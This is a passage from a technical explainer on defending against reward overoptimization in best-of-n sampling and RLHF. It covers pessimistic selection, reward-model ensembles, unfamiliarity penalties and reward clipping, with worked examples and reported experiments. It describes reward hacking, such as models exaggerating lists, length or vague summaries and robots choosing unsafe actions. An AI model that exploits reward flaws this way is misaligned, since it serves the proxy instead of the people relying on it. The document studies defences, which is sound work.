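Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can actually incur the ε√n term in its regret, using an example with only three responses. One of the three is worthless but gets the highest proxy reward, and for n = 400 and ε = 0.05 its base probability is one in 800. Best-of-400 returns it whenever it appears among the candidates, which happens 39% of the time. This response accounts for only half of the reward model's squared error, so a measured ε of 0.05 would not rule it out.

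The last row of the table is more favourable to best-of-n. When answers are simply right or wrong, as in the 5% example, the largest density ratio equals the average one, so best-of-n with a suitable n is close to the best possible. Huang and colleagues expect a larger gap for richer standards of quality, such as whether every step of a proof is correct.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that separates the two jobs of n. They call it InferenceTimePessimism, and it aims to sample from the distribution that maximizes

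$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{selected}}[\hat r]-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[(w-1)^2\right].$$

The second average is the chi-squared divergence, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. The solution gives each response the density ratio

$$w(y)=\max\!\left(0,\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below the cutoff are never returned. Above it, the density ratio rises in a straight line with the score, while a KL penalty makes it rise exponentially.

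Suppose the model writes each of the four answers to the question about the price of pens a quarter of the time. Best-of-n with a large n would then almost always return D, the wrong answer with the attractive formatting.

| Answer | Correct? | Proxy reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | 0% | 2% | 24% |
| B | yes | 1.6 | 0% | 37% | 33% |
| C | no | −0.7 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
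| D | no | 2.1 | 100% | 62% | 39% |

A small β concentrates the probability on the top-ranked answer. Increasing β spreads the probability out, which here raises the share of correct answers from zero to 57% and also gives C some probability again.

The algorithm samples approximately from this distribution in four steps.

1. Draw n responses from the base model and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the cutoff λ at which the average density ratio of these n responses is 1.
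3. Compute M, the density ratio of a response with the highest possible score.
4. Draw up to n fresh responses one at a time, accepting each with probability w(y)/M, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the base model.

The last step takes about M draws on average, where M is at most 1 + 1/β for rewards from 0 to 1, or 11 when β = 0.1. The same procedure with a KL penalty can take on the order of e^(1/β) draws, or about 22,000 for the same β.

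#### Why this counts as pessimism

For any policy, Cauchy–Schwarz says that the true reward is at least the proxy reward minus ε√C, where C is now that policy's own average density ratio. So ε√C is a penalty in the sense of Jin and colleagues, except that it applies to a whole policy and not to a single response. For any β it is at most βC/2 + ε²/(2β), and maximizing the proxy reward minus this larger penalty is the same as maximizing the objective above. Repeating the three-step argument for the pessimism theorem gives

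$$\text{regret}\le\varepsilon\sqrt{C}+\frac{\beta C}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta},$$

where C again refers to the comparison policy. With β = ε/√C the bound is 2ε√C, which is twice the penalty on the comparison policy. Apart from the constant, this matches the lower bound for any method. In the 5% example it guarantees an accuracy of 55%, a modest improvement on the 47% for best-of-55.

That calculation assumes exact sampling from the ideal distribution. Huang and colleagues prove that the sampled version has the same guarantee, up to constants, once n exceeds roughly 1/β times a logarithmic factor. Beyond that point, more candidates only bring the output closer to a fixed distribution, so the guarantee never gets worse. Actual performance can still drop as n grows if it was better than the guarantee.

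### The experiments

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They generated about 20,000 responses to each question and resampled from those. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, accuracy changed as follows relative to a single draw, with the reward models listed in order of size.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
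|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Pessimism turned a loss into a small gain with the weakest reward model, but was about ten points behind best-of-n with the strongest. The pattern was similar on MATH. With OASST, best-of-8,192 lost 20.1% and pessimism gained 10.3%, while with ARMO-RM, best-of-n was ahead, 102.1% to 91.4%. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model, many of the differences were within statistical noise.

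The comparison favours pessimism because the table reports the best β for each case but fixes n at 8,192, far beyond the point where best-of-n starts to perform worse with a weak reward model. Huang and colleagues say that best-of-n with a properly chosen n performs about as well. They attribute this to the tasks being scored as right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts little difference. Their small test on open-ended instructions, AlpacaEval-2.0, was too noisy to show which method was better.

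The implementation also departed from the algorithm by using the same responses to find the cutoff and to pick the answer, and by falling back on best-of-n whenever it accepted no response. This fallback slightly lowered accuracy at small n and small β. I think the results are good evidence that the method limits the damage from choosing too large an n, but not that it beats best-of-n with a carefully chosen n.

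### What a user would have to know

The error bound for best-of-n requires only ε, which a developer can estimate from labelled responses. If 10,000 labelled responses give an estimate of 0.05, a standard confidence bound for quantities between 0 and 1 puts the true ε below 0.063 with 95% confidence. Using 0.063 instead of 0.05 raises the limit for best-of-64 from 0.28 to 0.36. A few hundred labels are not enough, because a sample of 200 would miss the worthless one-in-800 response 78% of the time. The theorems treat each prompt separately, but the error bound also holds on average over real traffic if ε is measured over the same traffic.

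An ε of 0.05 is very hard to achieve when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 0.9 to answers that are right nine times in ten. Its scores are calibrated, but their root-mean-square error is 0.3, and with ε = 0.3 the bound exceeds 1 from n = 22 onwards. The bound exaggerates the danger here, because best-of-n chooses by score alone, so errors in opposite directions cancel among responses with the same score. The danger depends on whether the top-scoring responses are on average as good as their scores, which a developer can check more directly by labelling selected outputs.

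Another problem, which Sriraman and Block point out, is that multiplying every score by ten changes ε but not what best-of-n returns. For best-of-n, we can therefore rescale the scores with any increasing function that brings them closer to the true reward, and then measure ε on fresh labels. InferenceTimePessimism uses the scores' actual values, so rescaling them changes its output.

The regret bounds also depend on coverage, which is defined relative to a comparison policy that nobody can sample from. For right-or-wrong answers, coverage is one divided by the base model's accuracy, which can be measured with labels. For essays or advice, there is no obvious way to measure it. InferenceTimePessimism needs coverage to set β, but a rough guess is enough because getting β wrong by a factor of two raises the bound by only an eighth.

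The main theorems leave out their constants, but a supporting result in Huang and colleagues' proofs includes them. In the 5% example, the best guarantee from that result is a regret of at most 0.91, which means an accuracy of at least 9%. A single draw already achieves 5%. The direct calculation in the table did much better because it used the details of the example. A developer who wants a usable number would do better to make the same kind of calculation than to rely on the general theorem.

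### Average error and rare harm

If the reward model scores the running example's harmful outputs at 1 when they deserve 0, ε rises only from 0.05 to 0.05001. The error bound for best-of-64 alone would allow up to 28% of answers to be harmful. The KL limit is about the same, but the density ratio allows only 0.0064%.

Regret is also the same for a harmful answer and a useless one if both have a true reward of 0. Giving harm a true reward of −10,000 corrects this, but it raises ε to about 10 and the error bound for best-of-64 to 57. The density ratio directly limits the expected loss from harm to 64 in a million times 10,000, or 0.64. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is much looser here because it holds however the errors are distributed, and we already know that the harm is concentrated on rare outputs.

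InferenceTimePessimism has one safety advantage, which comes from the density ratio rather than the regret bound. The ideal distribution multiplies a response's probability by at most 1 + 1/β, so β = 1/63 keeps the cap at 64 however many candidates the developer draws. With best-of-n, the cap rises with every extra candidate. The β that is best for average quality can allow a higher cap than 64: in the 5% example it is 0.011, which gives a cap of about 90.

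The original pessimism theorem could protect against rare harm if someone had a valid penalty for each harmful response, but a penalty based on an average error cannot provide that protection.

### Is the method too conservative?

Huang and colleagues say their algorithm may be overly conservative when the reward model already underrates good responses. Yu and colleagues, who include one of the original authors, call it overly conservative in practice. Its chi-squared penalty depends only on how far probability has moved from the base distribution, so an unusual response gets the same penalty whether the reward model is badly wrong about it or exactly right. Yu and colleagues instead penalize each response's score according to how unfamiliar the response looks.

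*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) found the same weakness in experiments with up to 1,024 candidates. Best-of-n eventually lost accuracy as n grew, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early and missed gains available when the reward model was reliable. In their analysis, the right degree of caution depends on how scores are distributed near the maximum. If high scores are extremely rare, weighting responses linearly by score hardly raises the chance of choosing them, and a more aggressive rule does better. If many responses score near the maximum, caution prevents overoptimization and sacrifices little performance.

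Their method estimates this from the top scores on each prompt and adjusts the penalty between KL and chi-squared accordingly. It reached a higher peak in true reward than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the later decline of best-of-n. The estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates. More fundamentally, the method cannot determine from scores alone whether the top-scoring responses are scored accurately, since two reward models can produce identical score distributions and be right about different responses.

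Sriraman and Block, whose paper also shares an author with the original, question the framework itself. They note that in the original experiments a well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the chi-squared method, either in quality or in the number of samples needed. They measure the reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two base responses is better, instead of by squared error, and they measure performance by win rate instead of expected reward. With these changes, they prove that best-of-n is optimal for a well-chosen n and that the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than their own variant of best-of-n. They conclude that the earlier suboptimality result came from its assumptions, not from a basic limitation of best-of-n.

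This criticism is fair for chat assistants, whose developers usually have only comparison data. It is less helpful when some failures are much worse than others, because win rate counts a narrow loss and a disaster equally. Sriraman and Block show that a small disagreement rate does not guarantee small regret in expected reward.

Their variant avoids reward hacking by penalizing only the probability a policy assigns in excess of M times the base distribution's. If the penalty is strong enough to forbid any such excess, the policy with the highest expected proxy reward is the 1/M-quantilizer.

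## Ensemble minimums and other penalties for uncertainty

The pessimism theorem requires a penalty for each response that is at least as large as the reward model's error on it. One possible approach is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. If four reward models each overrate 20% of bad answers and their mistakes are independent, all four overrate only 0.16% of bad answers. If half of each model's mistakes come from one shared flaw, all four overrate at least 10%. Experiments show that reward models share many flaws, so ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't rule it out. A newer method penalizes responses that look unfamiliar. It has done well on school mathematics, but nobody has shown that its penalty is large enough either.

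### Three ways to combine scores

Developers usually build an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times on the same comparisons. Only the random seed changes, which sets the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine the resulting scores R₁ to R_k:

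$$\bar R=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad \min_i R_i,\qquad \bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\left(R_i-\bar R\right)^2.$$

These are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. In the example about the price of pens, B is a correct answer and D is a wrong one with attractive formatting. Suppose λ is 0.5 and five reward models score the two answers as follows.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
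|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.6, 1.4, 1.7, 1.5, 1.8 | 1.60 | 1.4 | 1.59 |
| D, if one model sees the mistake | 2.1, 2.4, 0.3, 2.2, 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.3 | 1.51 |
| D, if none does | 2.1, 2.4, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 | 2.20 | 2.0 | 2.19 |

If one model detects the mistake, the mean still selects D, while the minimum and the variance penalty select B. If no model detects it, all three methods select D.

The variance penalty treats high and low outliers alike. If four models score a response 1 and the fifth scores it 10, the penalized score is −3.68, below the lowest of the five. The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score quadruples the variance.

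The minimum has a different problem with reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores have no fixed zero. If one model scores every response to a prompt five points lower than the others, the minimum is that model's score, and the other models have no influence. The offset doesn't change how the mean ranks the responses, because it lowers all their means equally. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that minimums and medians are meaningless without a common zero. They add a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

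### When the minimum is a lower bound

Coste and colleagues note that the minimum protects against overestimates as long as at least one ensemble member does not overestimate. If this holds for all n candidates, the selected response is worth at least its minimum score. It can then be worse than another candidate by at most the amount that the minimum underestimates that candidate. This is a simple case of the pessimism theorem, and it does not require knowing the size of any member's error.

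The condition is easy to meet if members make independent mistakes. If four members each overrate 20% of bad answers, all four overrate a given bad answer with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.16%. Now suppose a shared flaw makes all four overrate the same 10% of bad answers, and each member independently overrates another 10%. All four then overrate just over 10% of bad answers. Adding six more members would reduce the rate to about one in ten million in the first case but leave it at about 10% in the second.

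Both rates matter more in best-of-n sampling, because a single bad answer that fools every ensemble member may be selected. The table shows the chance that at least one bad answer fools the whole ensemble, assuming that half of the candidates are bad.

| Candidates | One reward model | Four, independent | Four, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59% | 0.6% | 34% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 5% | 97% |
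| 512 | nearly 100% | 34% | nearly 100% |

A bad answer that every member overrates must still outscore the good answers to be selected, but taking the minimum lowers the good answers' scores too. If each of four members independently underrates 20% of good answers, 59% of good answers get too low a score from at least one member.

In the running example, harmful outputs have a base probability of one in a million, and best-of-64 draws one for at most 64 prompts in a million. Suppose a harmful output wins only if all four members overrate it. With independent mistakes, the rate of harm would fall to 0.1 in a million, a tenth of the base rate. With the shared flaw, it could be 6.4 in a million. But nobody can measure a figure like 20% on outputs this rare, and the members' training data probably contains no labelled examples of them.

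### Two experiments from 2023

Coste and colleagues repeated the 2022 overoptimization experiment with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with different seeds. In some runs, the experimenters flipped 25% of the training labels to simulate disagreement among human annotators.

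The experiments used best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats by the usual formula. The gold score never fell as n grew when the ensemble used the minimum or the variance penalty. With the mean, it fell only when the labels were noisy. At the largest n, the ensembles scored up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. This comparison favors the ensembles, because the gold score for a single reward model has already peaked by then and would have been higher at a smaller n. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped noticeably, but a fifth added little.

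In reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to stop it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Random label flips do not favour any particular kind of response. Human annotators can also err systematically, for instance by preferring longer answers, and every ensemble member then learns the same error. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion.

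They also asked where differences between ensemble members come from. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

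The measure on a Reddit summarization task was how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the base model. These are the results for the largest reward models, using the mean for both ensembles.

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The choice of combining rule mattered less. The mean usually performed best or close to it. The minimum did worse overall, though it slightly outperformed the mean for smaller models on this task. These tests used at most 64 candidates, which optimizes the scores much less than 12,500 candidates would, so they may understate the value of caution.

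The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 also favoured ensembles over single reward models, but its ratings showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

### Errors that members share

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that reinforcement learning had exaggerated, using ensembles with different pretraining seeds.

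| Training goal | Change in the outputs |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Lists appeared in about 50% of answers, against 8% in the human comparison data |
| Good summaries | Length doubled, and so did the longest sequence copied from the source |
| Factual summaries | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers |

These ensembles used the mean, but a minimum would probably not have prevented most of the changes. Summaries also grew longer when a single member supplied the reward, and all the members trained for factuality favoured short, vague summaries. Lists are a partial exception, since they rose to about 50% under only three of the five members.

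Best-of-n can exaggerate the same habits. If a base model uses lists in 8% of its answers, a batch of 64 answers has a 99.5% chance of including at least one with a list. If all the reward models overrate lists, nearly every selected answer could then contain one.

Ensemble members can share an error even when their scores differ. Suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries, and five reward models learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every extra 100 words. At 1,000 extra words, their scores range from 8 to 12, and the minimum still rises with every added word. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 would reverse this trend only after 5,000 extra words. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where strong selection leads.

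### Cheaper ensembles and deliberate variety

Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, so later work has mostly looked for ways to use less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several approaches. One gives a single shared network several scoring layers. Another trains low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. Adapters were more effective against reward hacking in a comparison of the two. A third approach averages the parameters of several reward models into one model. Other designs send each response to specialized parts of a network.

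These savings reduce the ensemble's variety. Members that share a network also share what it learned in pretraining, and differences in pretraining helped most in the 2023 experiments. Averaging parameters leaves only one score, so there is no minimum to take and no disagreement to measure.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, instead deliberately trained reward models that differed. A separate reward model, standing in for the true reward, chose the better summary in each pair. From these pairs they drew five training sets, in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time, and trained a reward model on each. They then trained a language model to improve on the base model under the least favourable of the five. Measuring improvement over the base model also cancels out differences in the reward models'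 zero points.

This ensemble was generally the best method when the training data favoured short summaries and the true reward favoured long ones. When the data favoured long summaries, a single reward model did better. An ensemble of successive checkpoints from one training run brought no gain. The designers knew in advance that length was the problem, and an ensemble built this way offers no particular protection against unanticipated biases.

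Fisch and colleagues also explain why adding reward models is not always safer. A set that is too small may contain no good approximation to the true reward. But if the set is too large, any change will score worse under at least one reward model, so the trained model stays almost identical to the base model.

### Pessimism in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained model defines an implicit reward equal to β times the logarithm of a response's density ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. DPO can overoptimize this implicit reward much as other methods overoptimize an explicit one.

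*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies an ensemble minimum to this reward. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one adapter on each. It then assigns each response the lowest probability any adapter gives it, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Before taking the minimum, it corrects each adapter for its zero point on the prompt. Without that correction, two adapters might combine like this:

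| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Lower value | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Y | 30% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Z | 10% | 40% | 10% | 20% |

If member 1 favoured X and member 2 favoured Z, a response Y that both rated fairly likely could still come first. To sample from the combined distribution, PEPO draws a response from one member and accepts it with probability equal to the lower of the two members' probabilities for that response, divided by the probability from the member it was drawn from. Here it accepts half of the draws. It rejects more draws when the members disagree more, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" after too many rejections.

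They prove that the minimum is a valid lower bound with probability at least 1 − δ, for the advantage of every response over the average response in the data. The proof requires at least

$$3.5\,\ln\frac{(\text{prompts})\times(\text{responses})^2}{\delta}$$

members. This is roughly the number needed if each member independently has a one-in-four chance of not overestimating, and the bound must hold for every prompt and pair of responses at once. The separate data make the members' sampling errors independent. The theorem also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, so no bias among annotators can mislead every member.

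The proof covers only the tabular case, in which the learner treats each prompt and response as a separate entry and doesn't generalize between entries. With 1,000 prompts, 100 possible responses and δ = 0.05, it requires 67 ensemble members. For a single prompt with 200-token responses and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it requires more than 16,000. The data needed also grows with the square of the number of responses, so no real dataset could be large enough.

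The main experiments used two or three members and applied the minimum token by token to save time. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended instructions, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons against the initial model when that model was a Llama model, and 87.2% when it was Mistral-7B. A DPO variant with a chi-squared penalty won 70.7% and 82.8%. Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse, while PEPO levelled off. Too many members hurt performance on two of the models because each member then had less data. The theorem requires far more members than the experiments used, so it does not explain these good results for average quality.

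### Penalizing what looks unfamiliar

If every ensemble member can make the same mistake on an unusual response, one alternative is to penalize unusual responses directly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. If a response contains a token that this data would not support, reinforcement learning gives that step the lowest possible value. The proxy reward model agreed with a gold reward model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses, but only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. Lack of support is therefore a useful warning sign, though the proxy still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of comparisons involving supported responses.

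Yu and colleagues apply a similar idea to best-of-n and call it caution. They train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce a reward model's internal activations after its tenth layer on ordinary responses from the base model. The predictor should be accurate on similar responses and inaccurate on strange ones. The selection score is the reward minus a multiple of the squared prediction error. Training the predictor requires prompts but no human labels, and scoring a response takes about twice as much compute as running the reward model alone.

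The main tests used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model, which had done better on GSM8K than others of similar size. The predictor learned only from answers to GSM8K training questions. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n up to 512, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
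| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removes most of the decline. It also raises the peak, which the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues rarely did. The penalty has to be strong. On a scale from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone), a weight of 0.2 raised the accuracy at n = 512 only from 71.2% to 72.5%, while a weight of 0.8 raised it to 81.0%. When the predictor learned to reproduce a random network's outputs instead of the reward model's activations, the best final accuracy was 74.9%.

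On BIG-Bench Hard, combining the reward model with the penalty halved the final accuracy compared with using the penalty alone. The penalty was therefore acting as a second reward model that scored how closely a response resembled typical GSM8K answers. A single sampled answer was correct at most about 17% of the time, so this resemblance must have correlated with correctness on these questions too.

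Formatting may explain part of the gain. The prompts asked for the final answer in a set form, and Yu and colleagues report that the penalty filters out responses that ignore this. In their case studies, the reward model often gave higher scores to long explanations without the required final line. A simple program could discard such responses before best-of-n, and comparing the penalty with that filter would show how much of the gain comes from recognizing bad reasoning. The penalty could also hurt performance on tasks where the best answer is unusual.

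### The theorem behind caution

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified setting, which they say is not a realistic model of language. Each response is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The true reward is a weighted sum of those numbers and depends only on certain directions, called "familiar" here. The proxy reward is wrong only in the other directions. The predictor trains on data that lie only in the familiar directions, so its error measures how far a response extends outside them.

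If the proxy's error varies as much as the true reward does, plain best-of-n gets 71% of the best candidate's true reward at any n. With caution, the shortfall stays below a constant, so the share approaches 100% as n grows. But the best candidate's true reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of ln n, so plain best-of-n also improves and never gets worse with more candidates. The theorem therefore does not describe the decline that caution prevents in the experiments.

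The training data also differ. In the experiments, the predictor learns from the base model's own responses, the same distribution that best-of-n samples from. In the simplest version of the theorem, which uses linear networks, such data would cover every direction, so the predictor would become perfect and the penalty would vanish. Something similar may happen in practice, since predictors that reproduced the activations more accurately gave lower final accuracy. Caution seems to rely on a predictor that is accurate but not too accurate, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the right level.

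### Whether any penalty is large enough

None of these penalties is known to meet the pessimism theorem's premise for a real language model. The variance penalty cannot meet it in general, because the penalty is zero when every ensemble member makes the same error. The minimum works only if at least one member does not overestimate, and every member probably overestimated in the cases of shared habits in the 2023 experiments. PEPO has a proof, but only for ensembles and datasets of impractical size. Caution requires a penalty weight at least as large as the proxy's error in the unfamiliar directions, but a developer who knew that error could correct it directly.

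A developer can still test the weaker premise that selected responses are rarely worth less than their penalized scores. To do this, the developer puts the scores on the same scale as the true reward and labels a sample of selected responses. If none of 300 responses falls short of its score, the failure rate on similar traffic is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million labels, as many as it would take to measure the base model's rate of harm directly.

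## Reward clipping and its effect on selection

Reward clipping requires only a score above which further gains stop counting, not an estimate of uncertainty. If a developer sets this cap separately for each prompt so that a tenth of base responses reach it, and breaks ties at random, best-of-n makes no response more than ten times as likely as under the base model, however large n is. The harm in the running example then stays below ten in a million. The guarantee fails if the developer uses the same cap for every prompt or doesn't break ties at random. Bounded rewards have also prevented severe collapses in reinforcement learning, partly by making training more stable, but a bound on the reward does not by itself limit rare harm.

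### What a cap changes

A hard cap t replaces each score r with min(r, t), while a saturating curve flattens gradually. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), levels off at 1. Its logarithm, the log-sigmoid, is almost a straight line when x is well below zero and levels off at 0 as x grows. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounding and reshaping rewards among the defences against overoptimization.

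Some clipping only keeps numbers in a convenient range. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard way to turn a checklist into a reward, which is to add the weights of the criteria a response meets, divide by the total of the positive weights, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. The unclipped score can't exceed 1, so the clip only raises negative scores to zero and doesn't lower the scores of overrated responses.

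Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the samples, so applying a strictly increasing function such as the sigmoid to the reward doesn't change its choice, apart from rounding. *Whether or Where?* (2026) accordingly audits reward models for best-of-n with a statistic that increasing transformations don't affect. A hard cap can change the choice, but only by creating ties. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the sigmoid also acts as a hard cap, because it rounds to exactly 1 for inputs above about 6.2.

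Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so capping the reward changes the objective. Suppose one policy always scores 1.5 and another scores 0 or 4 with equal probability. The second has the higher average, 2. With a cap of 2, its average drops to 1, and the first policy then has the higher average.

A cap can also change which answer best-of-n selects when the ranking combines several scores. In the earlier ensemble example, four of five reward models overrated the wrong answer D, and the mean selected it over the correct answer B. If we cap every model's score at 1.5 before averaging, B averages 1.48 and D averages 1.26, because high scores from four models can no longer make up for the low score from the fifth. Best-of-n still selects D if all five models overrate it.

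*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect to combine rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating a reference response on each quality, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores have the same sum, but the first response ranks higher when the log-sigmoids of the scores are added instead. In best-of-n experiments with up to 191 candidates, selecting by the sum of transformed scores produced more responses that beat the base model's median on both qualities than selecting by a weighted sum of raw scores.

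### Capped best-of-n as a quantilizer

Fix a prompt, and let t be the score that exactly a fraction q of the base distribution reaches. After capping at t, all responses in this top fraction tie. At least one of n candidates falls in it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When that happens, random tie-breaking returns a random draw from the top fraction, which is what a q-quantilizer returns. Otherwise best-of-n returns the best of the remaining candidates as usual. The density ratio of a response with proxy quantile F is therefore

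$$w(y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1-(1-q)^n}{q} & \text{in the top fraction } q,\\[2mm] nF^{\,n-1} & \text{below it.}\end{cases}$$

The top line is a probability divided by q, so it is at most 1/q. It also equals the sum 1 + (1 − q) + … + (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which has n terms, each at most 1, so it is at most n. The smallest term is (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, so the sum is at least n(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the highest value the bottom line can reach. Therefore, no density ratio exceeds the smaller of n and 1/q.

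The table applies this to the running example with q = 0.1, assuming that the reward model ranks the harmful outputs highest.

| Candidates | Chance that one is in the top tenth | Harm per million, capped | Harm per million, uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 3.4 | 4 |
| 16 | 81% | 8.1 | 16 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 9.99 | 64 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

The cap lowers quality somewhat if the ranking is accurate. The mean proxy quantile falls from 0.985 for ordinary best-of-64 to 0.950, the same as for best-of-19. But best-of-19 can make a response 19 times as likely, so the capped version has about half the worst-case risk for the same mean quantile.

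Clipping also lets a developer generate fewer candidates. The candidates are independent draws, so returning the first one to reach the cap has the same effect as choosing at random among all that do. The developer can draw one at a time and stop when one reaches the cap, which takes about 10 draws on average instead of 64. This is the rejection-sampling method for quantilizers, with a limit on the number of attempts.

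The right threshold is hard to find. If only 5% of responses reach a cap meant for 10%, the largest density ratio at n = 64 is about 19. Choosing at random among the six highest-scoring of 64 candidates avoids this difficulty. By the same argument as for choosing among the top ten of 640, no density ratio can exceed 64/6, or about 10.7, and the mean quantile is 0.946.

### One cap for every prompt

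A fixed cap corresponds to a different q on each prompt. These are the largest density ratios for best-of-64.

| Share of base responses that reach the cap | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 47 |
| One in a million | 64 |

On an easy prompt, where most responses reach the cap, selection is close to random and best-of-n achieves little. On a hard prompt where only the overrated harmful outputs reach the cap, it has no effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that a constraint's guarantee depends on the quantity it controls. A fixed cap controls the score, but the bound on harm depends on the share of responses above the cap. With Bradley–Terry rewards, that share is partly arbitrary because each prompt's scores have their own zero point.

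Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in reinforcement learning. Their transformation is the log-sigmoid of r − r_ref, where r_ref is a reference score for the prompt. For helpfulness, they set r_ref at the 85th percentile of the base model's scores. They estimated this percentile by sampling 64 responses to each training prompt and training two models to predict the mean and spread of the scores, which they assumed were normally distributed. Using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than the untransformed reward.

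### Breaking ties by another rule

If the original score breaks the ties, the result is ordinary best-of-n, with a density ratio of up to n. Any other tie-breaking rule that favours particular responses can also produce a ratio that high. Suppose a server generates 64 candidates in parallel and returns the first to finish among those that reach the cap. This favours short responses, and a harmful response, such as a command that wipes a database, can be very short. If harmful outputs always win ties, their rate returns to 64 in a million.

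A robot experiment shows how a second score can reintroduce the problem. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled short action sequences from a robot control model and used a simulator to predict which would break a safety rule. They added errors with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. One selection rule kept the candidates with no predicted violation, which all tied for safety, and from these chose the one with the best predicted progress on the task.

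This rule chose an action that was actually unsafe at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 with 75. Part of the rise may come from 268 decisions that the 5-candidate count leaves out because no candidate looked safe. Still, random tie-breaking would have removed any effect of extra candidates at the other decisions, because a random choice among the safe-looking candidates is a draw from the base distribution of safe-looking actions, however many candidates there are.

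### Satisficing

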